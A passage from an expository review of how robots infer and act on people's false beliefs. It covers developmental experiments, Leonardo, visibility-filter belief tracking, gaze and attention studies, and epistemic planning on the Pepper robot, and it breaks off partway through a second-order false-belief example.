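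The calculation also assumes that a child who tracks beliefs starts with no view about what the adult wants. Suppose instead that the child is 90% sure, from all that happy playing, that she has come back for her toy. Suppose too that someone who wants the toy would tug at the third box by mistake 1 time in 20, and that someone who wants anything else is equally likely to try any of the three. The chance that she wants the toy is then

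(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1/3) ≈ 0.57.

These numbers are invented, but they show that a child can take her beliefs fully into account and still fetch the toy. If the child starts only 50% sure, the answer drops to 0.13, and the child should open the third box. A child who combines beliefs with a reasonable guess about goals could therefore produce both of the three-box results, so the experiment does not show that toddlers ignore beliefs. It does show that the original game can't establish belief reasoning, because the man's apparent interest could explain the difference without it.

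A better test would keep the man's interest and the woman's trick the same in both conditions and change only what he saw. For instance, he could leave the room every time but sometimes watch through a window. The test would also let the child choose among at least three equally attractive toys, each in its own box, so that only the man's belief indicates which one he wants. With only two toys, a child could still succeed by assuming that anyone who was absent is mistaken.

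Two later experiments come closer to this. In *Eighteen-month-olds understand false beliefs in an unexpected-contents task* (2014), Buttelmann, Over and colleagues taught infants that certain boxes held toy blocks. An adult then reached for a box that now held a spoon, and the infants gave her a block or a spoon depending on what she believed was inside. This is much like Alice at the left cupboard, since the object in the box is a plausible thing to want and the helper has to disregard it.

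In *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022), toddlers judged helpers instead of helping. One helper opened the box that held the toy a character wanted, and another opened the other box. If both helpers had seen the toys move, toddlers preferred the one who opened the right box. If neither had, they preferred the one who opened the box where the toy used to be. This second preference is hard to explain as a preference for good results, because that helper's box did not contain the toy.

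### Adults and the locked boxes

Adults can reason about false beliefs, but they don't always do it when they have to act. The experiment by Breazeal and colleagues used bags of chips and packets of cookies, so a helper could not succeed just by fetching the only desirable item.

The 20 participants, aged 18 to 65, were students and staff at MIT. Each sat opposite a partner, who was really an actor, and had a packet of cookies and a bag of chips on a stool that the partner could not see. Participants could give the partner one of these or help in any other way except by talking. The boxes had combination locks with two working dials. The actor tried the numbers in order from zero, tugging at the lock each time, and always reached the right one, 21, after 30 to 45 seconds, which gave participants time to think.

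They did four tasks in random order:

- Task 1 had no swap. Both people saw the cookies go into box A and the chips into box B, and the partner then tried to open B. The partner wanted chips.
- In task 2, the experimenter swapped the food while the partner was out. The partner came back and tried A, wanting the cookies that used to be there.
- Task 3 added a third box, C, which held the key to box B. The key to A lay in plain view. After the same swap, the partner tried to open C. A participant had to realise that the partner wanted the key to B in order to get the chips, which were now in A.
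- Task 4 had two partners. The first missed the swap and the second watched it. Each then came in alone and tried box A, the first for cookies and the second for chips.

| Task | Partner's belief | Gave the right food | Helped another way | Did nothing | Gave the wrong food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No swap | true | 16 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2. Missed swap | false | 14 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3. Missed swap, key in third box | false | 13 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
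| 4a. First partner, missed swap | false | 14 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4b. Second partner, saw swap | true | 13 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The other ways of helping were mostly gestures. Some participants pointed to the right box or key, some pointed back and forth to show that the contents had changed places, and some laid out their own food as a map of where things were. One pried the locked box open, and another worked out the combination and signalled it with gestures. In task 3, pointing to the key on the table was almost as good as handing over the chips.

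Task 4 includes a comparison that the infant game lacks. Both partners tugged at the same box with the same contents, but the right food depended on whether the partner had seen the swap. A participant who ignored beliefs and went by the contents would have given both partners chips. Of the 20 participants, 14 gave the first partner cookies and none gave chips. However, because there were only two foods, a participant could also have succeeded by assuming that a partner who had been absent during the swap must be at the wrong box.

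Participants gave the wrong food more often when the partner was right (6 of 40 cases) than when the partner had a false belief (3 of 60). Four of those six errors involved the second partner in task 4, who had watched the swap. Participants may have carried over what they had just worked out about the first partner, or they may have lost track of the food. Either way, they treated a partner who was right as mistaken. In the kitchen example, this would mean handing Alice coffee after she had watched Bob swap the jars and gone to the correct door for her tea.

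### Leonardo's turn

The robot Leonardo sat in the participant's place and did the same tasks. It used one library of actions both to infer the person's goal and to plan its help. Each entry in the library linked a movement to the conditions it needed and its result. To get cookies from a locked box, for example, Leonardo had to undo the lock, open the lid, and then take the packet.

When Leonardo watches a person, it goes through the library in reverse. It matches the person's hand movement to one it could make itself, such as reaching for a lock. It then works out what opening that lock would allow, using its record of the person's beliefs to fill in each step. It keeps this record separate from its own beliefs and updates it only with things it judges the person can see. In task 3, Leonardo sees the partner's hand on box C and infers that the partner wants the key inside to open box B,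 where the partner thinks the chips are. Leonardo then checks its own beliefs, finds that the chips are in box A, and points to the key on the table.

Leonardo stops climbing when more than one next step is possible, and it settles on a single goal, so it cannot represent a 74% chance that Alice wants tea. Breazeal and colleagues recognised that in more complex settings it would need to track several possible goals, each with a probability.

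Leonardo's hands were too clumsy to pass a bag of chips, so the researchers gave it a control panel that opened either of two small boxes near the partner, one with chips and one with cookies. Leonardo used the panel to open the correct box in every task. When it had no panel and could only point, it pointed to where the food really was in tasks 2 and 4a and to the key in task 3. It did nothing in tasks 1 and 4b, where the partner was already at the right box.

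Leonardo tracked the actors and objects with a ten-camera motion-capture system accurate to a millimetre. The actors wore headbands and gloves with reflective markers, and every relevant object had its own pattern of markers, so Leonardo could identify a bag of chips or tell the two actors apart from the markers alone. The method for helping also assumes that the robot's own beliefs are true. The experiment therefore tested how well Leonardo reasoned, but not whether it could recognise people and objects by sight or form true beliefs about them. A robot in Alice's kitchen would have to do both.

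Breazeal and colleagues also tested the same abilities with a partner who was teaching. A teacher put pegs into every block she could see, but a barrier hid a blue block from her. Of 21 people who saw only pictures of the finished arrangement, 12 learned a rule that left the hidden block out, such as "fill all but blue". Of the 20 who watched the teacher in person, only 1 learned such a rule, and 6 learned "fill all of the holes". A simulated Leonardo learned "all" when it took the teacher's view into account and "all but blue" when it did not. A household robot will also need to take its teacher's view into account if Alice shows it how to tidy the jars and overlooks one behind the kettle.

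### People as a standard for robots

Breazeal and colleagues were surprised that so many adults got these tasks wrong. Across all five rows of the table, participants gave the right food 70 times out of 100 and the wrong food 9 times. They had been told to help, had time to think and had nothing else to do, so people in a busy kitchen may well do worse.

Matching their accuracy would not make a robot good enough. If it gave Alice the wrong thing 9% of the time and helped her ten times a day, she would get something she didn't want on about six days in ten. A robot can also be held to a higher standard than a person because it can store where the jars are, and who saw them move, without forgetting. The range of help people gave is a better model for robots than their accuracy. When people were unsure, or handing over food was not the best option, they could point, use their own food to show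 what was where, or break into the box.

Leonardo's lack of recorded errors does not show that it was more accurate than the participants. Breazeal and colleagues list one outcome for each task with the panel and one without, and do not say how many runs they did. A robot that gave the wrong food as often as the participants did on each task would still complete all five tasks once without a wrong item about 61% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 9%, a robot would need 32 runs in a row without a mistake.

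Those runs should include plenty of partners who are right, because the adults did worst with them. The toy-swapping game, which Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi later simulated with a robot in the child's place in *Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction*, includes such partners. But it has only one toy, so a robot could do well on half of the game by always fetching the toy. A harder test would have two partners at the same box who want different things because they saw different things.

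## How a robot can track what a person has seen

Leonardo relied on motion capture to tell which partner had watched the swap. A household robot has to use images from its own camera to work out who saw what and to estimate q, the chance that Alice saw Bob swap the jars.

### Two maps and a filter

The usual method, which Leonardo uses, is to keep two lists of objects and their places, one for the robot and one for Alice. The robot updates Alice's list only with objects she could have seen.

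Kolb and Feigh (2024), in *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, write the method as two functions. The visibility filter, Φ, takes a list of objects O and the region V that someone can see, and keeps the objects inside that region:

Φ(O, V) = the objects in O that lie within V

The update function, B, uses those objects to revise an old map. At each moment t, the robot applies both functions twice:

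robot's map(t) = B( Φ(scene(t), robot's view), robot's map(t − 1) )

Alice's map(t) = B( Φ(robot's map(t), Alice's view), Alice's map(t − 1) )

The second line filters the robot's map instead of the scene, because the robot knows the scene only through its own sensors. In the kitchen, the method runs like this:

| Moment | Robot sees | Robot's map (left / right) | Alice could see | Robot's estimate of Alice's map |
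|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice puts the jars away | both jars | tea / coffee | both jars | tea / coffee |
| Bob swaps them while Alice is out | both jars | coffee / tea | neither jar | tea / coffee |
| Alice comes back to closed doors | neither jar | coffee / tea | neither jar | tea / coffee |

In the second row, nothing gets through Alice's filter, so her map still shows the tea on the left. The robot needs no special rule for false beliefs. It also doesn't treat everyone who leaves the room as mistaken. If Bob had swapped the jars before Alice left, her map would have changed along with the robot's.

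### From camera images to someone's beliefs

Kolb and Feigh first tried this in a flat, tile-based video game. With two colleagues, they then moved to a simulated three-dimensional house in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (April 2026). They equate a belief state with the first level of situation awareness, which is knowing what is present and where. Their robot works in six steps:

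1. It finds the objects. A detector called OWLv2 searches the image for classes that the designers describe in words, so "red cup" and "blue cup" can be separate classes. A second model traces each object's outline, and a depth camera gives its distance.
2. It matches what it sees to what it remembers. If its map has one mug on the table and one on the shelf, and it now sees a mug by the sink, it must decide which mug moved. Within each class, it picks the pairing with the smallest total distance.
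3. It finds the person and the way they are facing. Head direction is unreliable from across a room, so the robot uses the direction of the hips and shoulders instead.
4. It works out what the person can see. It takes the objects in its own map that fall within the person's field of view and draws a straight line from the person to each one. If the line hits a wall, the person can't see the object. This is ray casting.
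5. It fills in the gaps. When the person reappears after a spell out of sight, a route-finding algorithm called A* guesses how they got there, and the robot repeats step 4 along the route.
6. It updates the person's map, using the matching rule from step 2.

The matching depends on a fixed number of objects. Kolb and colleagues assume that the robot starts with a complete map and receives a notice whenever an object enters or leaves the house. If Bob brought home a second jar of tea without telling the robot, the robot could conclude that the first jar had moved.

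Step 4 would fail in Alice's kitchen. The system treats only walls as obstacles, because other things seldom blocked the view in the simulated house. When Alice turns towards the closed cupboards, no wall stands between her and the jars, so the robot would record that she can see both. It would then correct her map before she had touched a door. When she opened the left door, it would conclude that she wanted coffee, which is the mistake the second map is meant to prevent. To fix this, the robot could treat closed doors as walls, but it would then have to recognise every door, drawer and lid and track which are open.

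Step 5 has a similar weakness, because the robot checks the guessed route against its current map. Suppose Alice walks through the kitchen while the robot is looking elsewhere. Bob then swaps the jars while the robot watches, and the robot next sees Alice in the garden. It will infer that she saw the jars in their new places, although she passed them before the swap. Kolb and colleagues list using past object locations as future work.

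### An error measured in metres

To score the robot's estimate, Kolb and colleagues compare two maps with a measure called Summed Minimum Cost by Class, or SMCC. For each class of object, it finds the pairing between the maps with the smallest total distance, then adds up the distances:

SMCC(A, B) = sum over all classes of the smallest total distance between A's objects and B's objects in that class

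They divide the result by the number of objects, which gives an average disagreement in metres.

Suppose Alice's two cupboards are 2 metres apart. Bob swaps the tea and coffee jars between them, and two identical spoons in a drawer also trade places. Alice's map now differs from the true scene by 2 metres for the tea and 2 metres for the coffee. The spoons add no error because they are interchangeable. The total error is 4 metres over four objects, or 1 metre per object. If the designers had used one class called "jar" for both the tea and the coffee, the error would have been zero and the score would not have reflected the swap. Kolb and colleagues say that any object that matters individually should have its own class.

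Averaging can also hide the errors a helper most needs to avoid. In a kitchen with 40 objects, a robot that placed each one 0.25 metres from its correct position would have an average error of 0.25 metres. A robot that mixed up the positions of Alice's tea and coffee but placed everything else correctly would hand her the wrong jar, even though its average error would be lower, at 0.1 metres.

### The house after the party

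In the main test, "Parents are Out!", a person leaves a tidy house and most of the objects move while they are away, as if the children had thrown a party. The person then returns and walks through the rooms for about a minute while the robot follows. On average, the robot's estimate of the person's map was off by 0.356 metres per object.

Some of the error in the robot's estimate of the person's map comes from the simulator, which doesn't report exactly where the cameras point. Even when nothing in the house had moved, the error reached almost 0.25 metres when the robot used its own perception. The most important comparison is with a robot that assumes the person knows the true layout. Its error would equal the distance between the person's map and the true layout, which was much larger than the error from tracking what the person had seen.

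Kolb and colleagues then replaced parts of the system with correct answers from the simulator, to see which part caused the errors:

| What the robot used | Mean error (metres) |
|---|---|
| Its own object detection and pose estimate, and a guessed path | 0.356 |
| The same, with the true body pose | 0.347 |
| The same, with the true path | 0.344 |
| The same, with no path between sightings | 0.345 |
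| The simulator's answers for objects, pose and path | 0.360 |

The guessed path worked no better than no path, perhaps because a robot that follows someone rarely loses sight of them. The test is therefore weak evidence about the value of step 5, which a robot would need most after being busy in another room.

It is also hard to tell how much an average error of 0.356 metres would matter to a helper. If every location is off by about 36 centimetres, most jars are still placed in the right cupboard. But the same average could come from one object in eight being off by nearly 3 metres and the rest being exactly right.

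A more serious limitation is that the person was simulated too. This simulated person noticed every object in view and updated their map using the same matching rule as the robot. The test therefore shows that the robot can work out what its own rule would produce from a different viewpoint, but not whether real people's beliefs follow that rule.

Kolb and colleagues also tested how well a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, chose which misplaced objects to mention. They gave it nine activities, from making a sandwich to taking a shower, at six points in the same walk, and compared its choices with a handmade list of what each activity needs. When the model received all the objects at once, it found 86% of the relevant ones, but only 56% of its picks were relevant. When it reasoned about one object at a time, it found 41% of the relevant ones, and 77% of its picks were relevant.

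They favour the second method because they expect people to prefer too few recommendations to wrong ones. The earlier rule for speaking favours the first. If ten misplaced objects matter to Alice's cooking, the first method produces about 15 remarks, of which 8.6 are useful, and the second about 5, of which 4.1 are useful. The first therefore interrupts her ten more times and saves her 4.5 more searches, which is worthwhile if a search takes more than about 2.2 times as long as a remark. A 60-second search and a 5-second remark easily meet that condition. But the rule doesn't account for how annoying fifteen remarks in a row would be.

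Finally, they ran the same code on a real robot, a Stretch RE2. They report that it could keep a map, find a person and infer a belief state, though with "substantial hardware limitations" on the map. They give no accuracy figures for the real robot.

### When the robot misses something

Because Alice's filter starts from the robot's map, any mistake in that map can spread to the estimate of the person's map. Kolb and Feigh show this in their earlier study of a game where a person and a robot cook soup together. A player put a plate down on a counter outside the robot's view. The robot's map still had the plate in the player's hands, and so did its estimate of the player's map, even though the player knew the plate was on the counter.

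*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026), which tests language models on household stories, covers this case with the rule that anyone who successfully moves an object knows where it ended up. The robot could use this rule, but only if it could represent that the player knows where the plate is and the robot doesn't. A plain list of objects and places can't record this difference.

*Latent Emission-Augmented Perspective-Taking (LEAPT) for Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Lim and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that can infer when a person knows something the robot can't see. LEAPT learns from recorded runs to generate many complete scenes that fit what the robot can see. For each scene, it generates what the person would see from where they are standing, and then a belief based on that view. Suppose Alice is looking into an open cupboard that faces away from the robot. Some of the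 generated scenes will have tea in the cupboard and others coffee, but in all of them Alice knows which it is, so the robot can ask her.

In a simulated false-belief test, a person saw which of two boxes held a drill and walked away, and the robot then sometimes switched the boxes. LEAPT correctly predicted the person's false belief after a switch, while simpler models trained on the same data did not. Chen and colleagues also tested LEAPT with 12 people in virtual reality on two other tasks, and it again predicted better than the simpler models. However, they scored these predictions against beliefs they had worked out from what each person told the robot. If someone looking at a brown table said only "table", the researchers recorded their belief as equally divided among all the kinds of table. The person could see which table it was, so the score measured how well the system interpreted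 the message.

More cameras would also leave fewer gaps in what the robot sees. An older system, described in *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2020), combined the views of four robots into one map. The researchers asked it 200 questions about where a person thought a particular cup was, in rooms with 12 to 16 cups in only a few colours and materials. It answered 81% correctly, compared with 39% for picking a cup of the right kind at random. Combining the views also helped it follow the cups themselves, as did keeping track of who was holding them. It located 88% of objects when it did both, and 82% when it combined the views but did not track who was holding the cups.

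On another 100 questions, with one camera and more varied objects, Yuan and colleagues report 94% accuracy. Some of these questions were about helping. In one example, someone empties a milk box, and a man then reaches for it. If he didn't see it being emptied, the system gives him a different box, but if he did, it passes him the empty one because he presumably wants to throw it away. The correct answers came from annotations of the videos, so this test, like "Parents are Out!", assumes that people believe what they were in a position to see.

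### What people say they know

Kolb and Feigh had thirty participants play the soup game in four kitchens, seeing only a few tiles in front of them. Every 30 seconds, the researchers paused the game and asked two multiple-choice questions, such as where the nearest tomato was or how many more soups the team could make. They then replayed each game and compared the players' answers with those predicted from the robot's estimate of each player's map.

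Even when the robot could see the whole kitchen, the predictions agreed with the answers only 55% to 75% of the time. Agreement did not fall significantly when the robot saw less. When GPT-4, a language model, replaced the handwritten rules for answering questions, agreement was slightly higher with a full view of the kitchen (p = 0.09) and about the same with a partial one. Both methods used the same map, so better reasoning would not have fixed any errors in it.

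The robot's predictions matched the players' answers about as well as the true state of the kitchen did, so in this game, tracking what each player had seen was barely more accurate than assuming that players knew everything. Kolb and Feigh explain that players soon saw any change that affected the questions, but did not always remember it. The game therefore produced few false beliefs like Alice's, but players made many errors about objects they had seen in full view, which a visibility filter can't represent.

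That makes it a poor test of the filter, but it is also a reason to question the assumption behind the filter. A home with closed cupboards and people coming and going should produce many more missed changes. Nobody had collected such answers in a realistic home or workplace when Kolb and colleagues published their house study in 2026.

### Looking without noticing

Research on driving has tested more directly whether people notice what they look at. For *Modeling Drivers’ Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance* (2024), Biswas, Gupta and colleagues had 20 people drive through virtual towns in a headset that tracked their eyes. The drivers pressed a button whenever they noticed a new vehicle or pedestrian. The researchers then tried to predict from each driver's gaze which road users the driver was aware of.

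| Method | Accuracy | Correct when it predicts "unaware" | Share of unnoticed road users found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict "unaware" | 53.0% | 53% | 100% |
| Aware if looked at in the last 10 seconds | 46.9% | 41% | 54% |
| Handmade gaze features | 65.5% | 66% | 69% |
| Trained neural network | 72.3% | 73% | 77% |

The rule that a driver is aware of whatever they have looked at did worse than giving the same answer every time. The rule counts only the last 10 seconds of looking, which may explain part of this, since a driver who noticed a van 15 seconds ago still knows about it. But that doesn't explain the errors in the last column, where the rule treated 46% of the road users that drivers hadn't noticed as noticed, because the drivers' eyes had passed over them.

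The handmade features come from *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism* (2021), which took account of peripheral vision as well as the exact point of gaze. A robot that relies only on the point of gaze can either overestimate or underestimate what a person has noticed. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) points out that gaze doesn't show whether someone took in what they looked at, and that it reveals very little about peripheral vision, which covers over 95% of the visual field. Drivers can notice a cyclist without looking straight at one.

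Biswas and colleagues got much of their improvement from details that only an eye tracker can supply. For example, including data from while the eyes were jumping from one place to another lowered the network's accuracy to 66.7%. *Will You Be Aware?* (Qu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), another headset study, used eye movements to predict how aware people were of sudden events, such as a patient vomiting, while they practised chest compressions on a mannequin. The model was right 83.0% of the time for people whose data was not used in training. More aware participants made larger and faster eye movements and spent less time looking at the headset's graphics.

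Few people will wear an eye tracker for everyday tasks such as making tea, and a robot across the room has much less information about where they are looking. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, photographed a man looking at one of several objects on a table. With four objects, GPT-5.2 identified the right one 31% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. GazeLLE, a model built for reading gaze, scored 47%, and people scored 76% on a similar set of photographs. The models relied mainly on where the head was pointing. When the head and eyes pointed to different objects, GazeLLE was right only 16% of the time, although further training on such photographs raised this to 34%. Newer models than GPT-5.2 may do better. Kolb's robot uses the torso, which is a less precise guide than the head. The torso may be enough to tell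 which part of a room someone could see, but not what they looked at.

People can also miss something in plain view because they are attending to something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, pooled 14 studies and found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed a fully visible stimulus. Researchers design these experiments to make people miss things, so the rates in an ordinary kitchen are probably lower. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes similar failures outside the laboratory. About 58% of police trainees and a third of experienced officers missed a gun on the dashboard during a simulated traffic stop, and many pedestrians, especially those on the phone, walked past a clown on a unicycle without noticing.

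Alice was on the phone too. Suppose that Bob swaps the jars in front of her while she is talking. The filter lets both jars through, so the robot sets q to 1, and when she later opens the left cupboard, it puts the chance that she wants tea at 0.1. If someone in her position would notice the swap only 60% of the time, q should be 0.6, and the chance that she wants tea is

0.9 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.42.

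The robot would be 90% confident in a guess that has about a 50% chance of being right. With the better estimate, it should tell her about the swap instead of reaching for a jar.

Kolb and colleagues suggest replacing "seen" with a confidence value that could depend on how long the object was in view or how far it was from the centre of the person's gaze. Time in view may not work well for unexpected objects. *Now or never* (Wood and Simons, 2019) reports three experiments with more than 1,500 people in which doubling or tripling the time an unexpected object stayed on screen barely changed how many people noticed it. Those who noticed it did so soon after it appeared. A robot that grew steadily more confident that Alice had seen the contents of an open cupboard as she stood facing it would often be wrong about anything she wasn't looking for.

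What a person attends to may matter more than what is in her view. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026), 30 people worked alongside a four-legged robot in a cluttered room, guided by either augmented-reality glasses or a map on a phone. People wearing the glasses didn't have to look down at a map, but they were no more aware of the room, because they looked at the graphics instead.

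### Forgetting, hearsay and inference

Once an object enters Alice's map, it stays there until she sees something different. Yuan and colleagues call this assumption the principle of inertia. It is reasonable for a ten-minute absence, but if Alice put the tea away three weeks ago, she may have forgotten where she put it and have no belief about its location, rather than a false one. *MAAD* (2021), a model of drivers' attention, instead lets awareness of an object fade as the driver forgets it and rise again when the driver looks at it. A household robot could do the same over days, but it would need to know how fast people forget where they keep things, and that rate is surely different for things they use often, such as tea, and things they rarely use, such as a fondue set.

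People also learn from each other where things are. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* sets out rules for how messages change beliefs. A message can give someone a false belief, but only once they have received it. If a message conflicts with what they can see at the time, they believe what they see. A later message can replace an older belief. These rules are for a test of language models, and real people don't always follow them. For example, Alice might well ignore Bob's text about the tea if he has played this trick before.

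When the robot can't observe the source of a false belief, it may still be able to infer the belief from the person's actions. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021) had teams of three search a collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. Players could leave numbered markers outside rooms, but one player on each team had a key with the meanings of two numbers swapped. A program called ToMCAT tried to identify that player from the markers each player placed and the victims each had in view. It was right in 65% of 52 missions, where guessing would give 33%.

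On 12 further missions, ToMCAT scored 41% and human observers scored 33%, a difference of about one mission. Soares and colleagues attribute its mistakes largely to players who hardly used the markers or used them for their own purposes, such as marking rubble. ToMCAT also did not use anything the players said to one another, although a player who learned the right key from teammates would no longer have the false belief. And it started with the information that exactly one player had the odd key, whereas a robot watching Alice would not have advance information that she is wrong about anything.

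People also draw conclusions about things they haven't seen. When Alice opens the left cupboard and finds coffee, she learns something about the tea as well. Three ways of updating her map give three different answers:

| Rule | Coffee | Tea |
|---|---|---|
| The matching rule that Kolb and colleagues print | left | left |
| The rule in *From Belief Inference to Task Action* | left | unknown |
| What Alice would probably conclude | left | right |

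The matching rule updates Alice's believed locations only for the objects she sees, so it leaves the tea in the left cupboard even though she can see it isn't there. The second rule removes the tea from that cupboard but doesn't guess where it went. Alice knows there are two jars and two cupboards, so she will suspect that the jars were swapped. A robot using the first rule would expect her to keep searching the left cupboard, while one using the second might tell her where the tea is when she is already reaching for the other cupboard.

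## How robots plan help around a false belief

A robot that has worked out what Alice believes still has to decide what to do about it. Some researchers use logic and automated planning for this, and others use probabilities. Both methods have worked in simulation and in small demonstrations, but people have to supply a great deal in advance.

### Finding the plan that will fail

An ordinary automated planner starts with a scene, a goal and a list of actions, and searches for a sequence that reaches the goal. In epistemic planning, actions can change what agents believe as well as the physical world. The planner also stores statements such as "Alice believes that the bowl is in cabinet 1", and its actions can include telling people things.

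Shvo, Hari and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind*, ran an epistemic planner called RP-MEP on Pepper, a semi-humanoid robot. Their example also has an Alice and a Bob. Alice puts a bowl in cabinet 1 and leaves the kitchen. Bob moves it to cabinet 2 and leaves too, and Pepper sees him do it. Alice comes back and takes a can of soup from cabinet 3. According to the paper's companion document, *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind (Technical Appendix)*, Pepper then works through these steps:

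1. It updates everyone's beliefs. Each action in its list comes with a condition for noticing it. To notice someone taking a thing out of a cabinet, a person must be in the kitchen. Alice was not, so her belief about the bowl stays as it was.
2. It works out her goal and her plan. For each goal on a list, it looks for a cheap plan that includes what Alice has already done. Picking up soup would be a wasted step if she were making coffee, so she is probably making soup. Given her beliefs, she will look for the bowl in cabinet 1.
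3. It finds a plan that would work. Using its own beliefs, it plans how Alice could reach the same goal, and the answer is to take the bowl from cabinet 2.
4. It compares the two plans. Alice thinks that the first will work and the second won't, and Pepper thinks the opposite.
5. It looks for something it can say or do that would end the disagreement about both plans.

Leonardo made the same switch from the person's beliefs to its own between steps 2 and 3. The last step is new, and the obvious way of writing it down has a loophole:

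| What Pepper does | Will taking the bowl from cabinet 1 work? | Will taking the bowl from cabinet 2 work? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Alice: yes. Pepper: no | Alice: no. Pepper: yes |
| Tells Alice where the bowl is | Both: no | Both: yes |
| Moves the bowl back to cabinet 1 | Both: yes | Both: no |
| Tells Alice that the bowl isn't in cabinet 1, and moves it somewhere else | Both: no | Both: no |

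In the bottom row, Alice and Pepper agree about everything, but Alice has no idea where her bowl is. Pepper has met its goal by making both plans useless. Shvo and colleagues ruled this out by requiring that Pepper believe at least one of the plans will work and believe that Alice also believes that same plan will work. Only the two middle rows meet this condition.

The researchers chose between those two rows themselves, allowing Pepper only to communicate so that this example would produce a spoken answer. Pepper's planner then produced two messages, which a template turned into "If you're looking for Bowl1, it's in Cabinet2, not in Cabinet1." The planner did not weigh what would suit Alice, so the example does not show the fifth ability on the earlier list, choosing between telling and doing.

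Moving the bowl back also has a side effect that the added condition does not cover. Bob has left the kitchen believing that the bowl is in cabinet 2. If Pepper returns it to cabinet 1 while he is out, Alice's belief becomes true but Bob's becomes false.

### Why the robot needs a logic of belief

Logicians often describe a person's beliefs by listing the possible worlds (ways things could be) that the person has not ruled out. The person believes a statement if it is true in every world on the list. After Bob moves the bowl, Alice's list contains only worlds with the bowl in cabinet 1, so the real world is not on it.

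S5, a common logic of knowledge, doesn't allow this. It requires that whatever an agent knows is true, so the real world must always be on the agent's list. S5 can come closest to Alice's state by listing both cabinets, which represents her as unsure. A robot using it would expect her to try either cabinet or to ask, but she will walk straight to the wrong one. The appendix criticises an earlier epistemic planning system for robots because it used S5 and could reason only about what people knew.

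RP-MEP uses a logic called KD45, named after four rules. For Alice, they are:

- K: if she believes one thing, and believes that it implies another, she believes the other thing too.
- D: she never believes both a statement and its opposite.
- 4: if she believes something, she believes that she believes it.
- 5: if she doesn't believe something, she believes that she doesn't.

None of these requires her beliefs to be true. D only requires them to be consistent, so her list must keep at least one world, but not necessarily the real one.

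K still makes Alice a perfect reasoner who draws every conclusion that follows from her beliefs, and the adults in the locked-box experiment were far from perfect reasoners. RP-MEP partly avoids this assumption by storing only simple statements about what is so and who believes it, without "or" or "if". That makes planning faster, but Alice's stored beliefs cannot include a general belief such as "if the coffee is on the left, the tea must be on the right". The modeller would have to write that inference into the actions.

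### Testing the helper, and making it wrong

Shvo and colleagues tested how much this method helps a simulated person. Their problems included 15 searches for a medical kit, 30 problems adapted from planning competitions, 15 about keeping a secret, and some scenes in a home. The robot acts first, and then the person carries out her plan. If the plan fails, she searches every part of the room she is in, then moves to the nearest room and searches that, and so on. The robot's helpfulness depends on how much effort the person's plan takes with and without its help.

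In one condition, the robot has false beliefs of its own. It sincerely sends Bob to the wrong room for the medical kit, and he takes longer than he needed to. This condition is valuable because most of the work in this field assumes that the robot is right. How much a mistaken robot matters depends on what a wrong tip costs. Suppose that a correct tip saves Bob four minutes and a wrong one wastes two. If the robot is right with probability r, its tips save him

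4r − 2(1 − r) = 6r − 2

minutes on average, so he gains from listening whenever r is above 1/3. That is a low bar, and it is low only because a wrong tip costs Bob nothing but time.

The secret-keeping problems leave less room for error. In the home version, Bob wants to tell Alice about Eve's birthday party. Eve has said goodbye, but she is still just outside the open door, looking for something in her bag. Bob's goal is itself about beliefs, since Alice should learn the secret and Eve shouldn't. If he speaks now, he fails permanently, because no action can make Eve forget what she heard. Pepper can warn him with a message or close the door, but it can't wait for proof that he needs help, as it could when someone is rummaging in a cupboard.

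Without help, the cost of Bob's plan is infinite, so the robot counts as infinitely helpful under this measure. This is awkward because a single such case would make any average infinite, and a spoiled surprise would score the same as a fatal accident. A robot with a false belief could also do unlimited harm here, for example by leaving the door open because it wrongly assumed that Eve had gone.

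In the medical-kit, secret-keeping and home problems, Pepper worked out the person's goal and plan in under 1.5 seconds and found a way to help in under 2.5 seconds more. The competition problems need longer plans. There, working out the goal and plan could take minutes, and finding a way to help could take up to five more, too slow to help Alice find the bowl.

The main cause is the number of statements about beliefs that the planner has to consider. With ten facts, each of which can be true or false, there are 20 statements. Adding "Alice believes that" or "Alice doesn't believe that" to the front of each, and doing the same for two other people, gives up to 120 more. Each further layer of belief multiplies the number by six, so there are up to 720 statements at two layers and 4,320 at three. Pepper can handle the bowl task in real time because it needs only one layer.

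The researchers also filmed Pepper in three scenes for a study of how viewers rated the robot. In one, Alice sits with her back to her phone charger while Bob walks off with it, and Pepper fetches a spare from the bedroom. The planning ran live, with each pass taking under a second, but the physical work was staged. Someone stopped the camera and put the charger in Pepper's hand, and in the party scene the researchers closed the door themselves. They also told Pepper what Bob's goal was and wrote a rule that treated anyone standing close enough to the charger as picking it up. The films are good evidence that the planner can keep up with a simple scene, but not that Pepper could cope with a different one.

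### Keeping track of what people think others believe

RP-MEP needs a limit on how many layers of belief it considers. *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Dissing and Bolander, 2020) avoids that limit on another Pepper robot by storing the possible worlds themselves. Whenever somebody acts, the system makes two copies of the worlds, one in which the action has happened and one in which it hasn't. It uses the first copy to represent the beliefs of anyone who saw the action, and the second for anyone who missed it, who also keeps all their earlier beliefs about other people. The system then drops the worlds that nobody's beliefs lead to.

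They tested this with a second-order false-belief task. Three people, A, B and C, begin with a red cube in box 1, and then:

1. A leaves the room.
2. B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves.
3. C moves it back to box 1.
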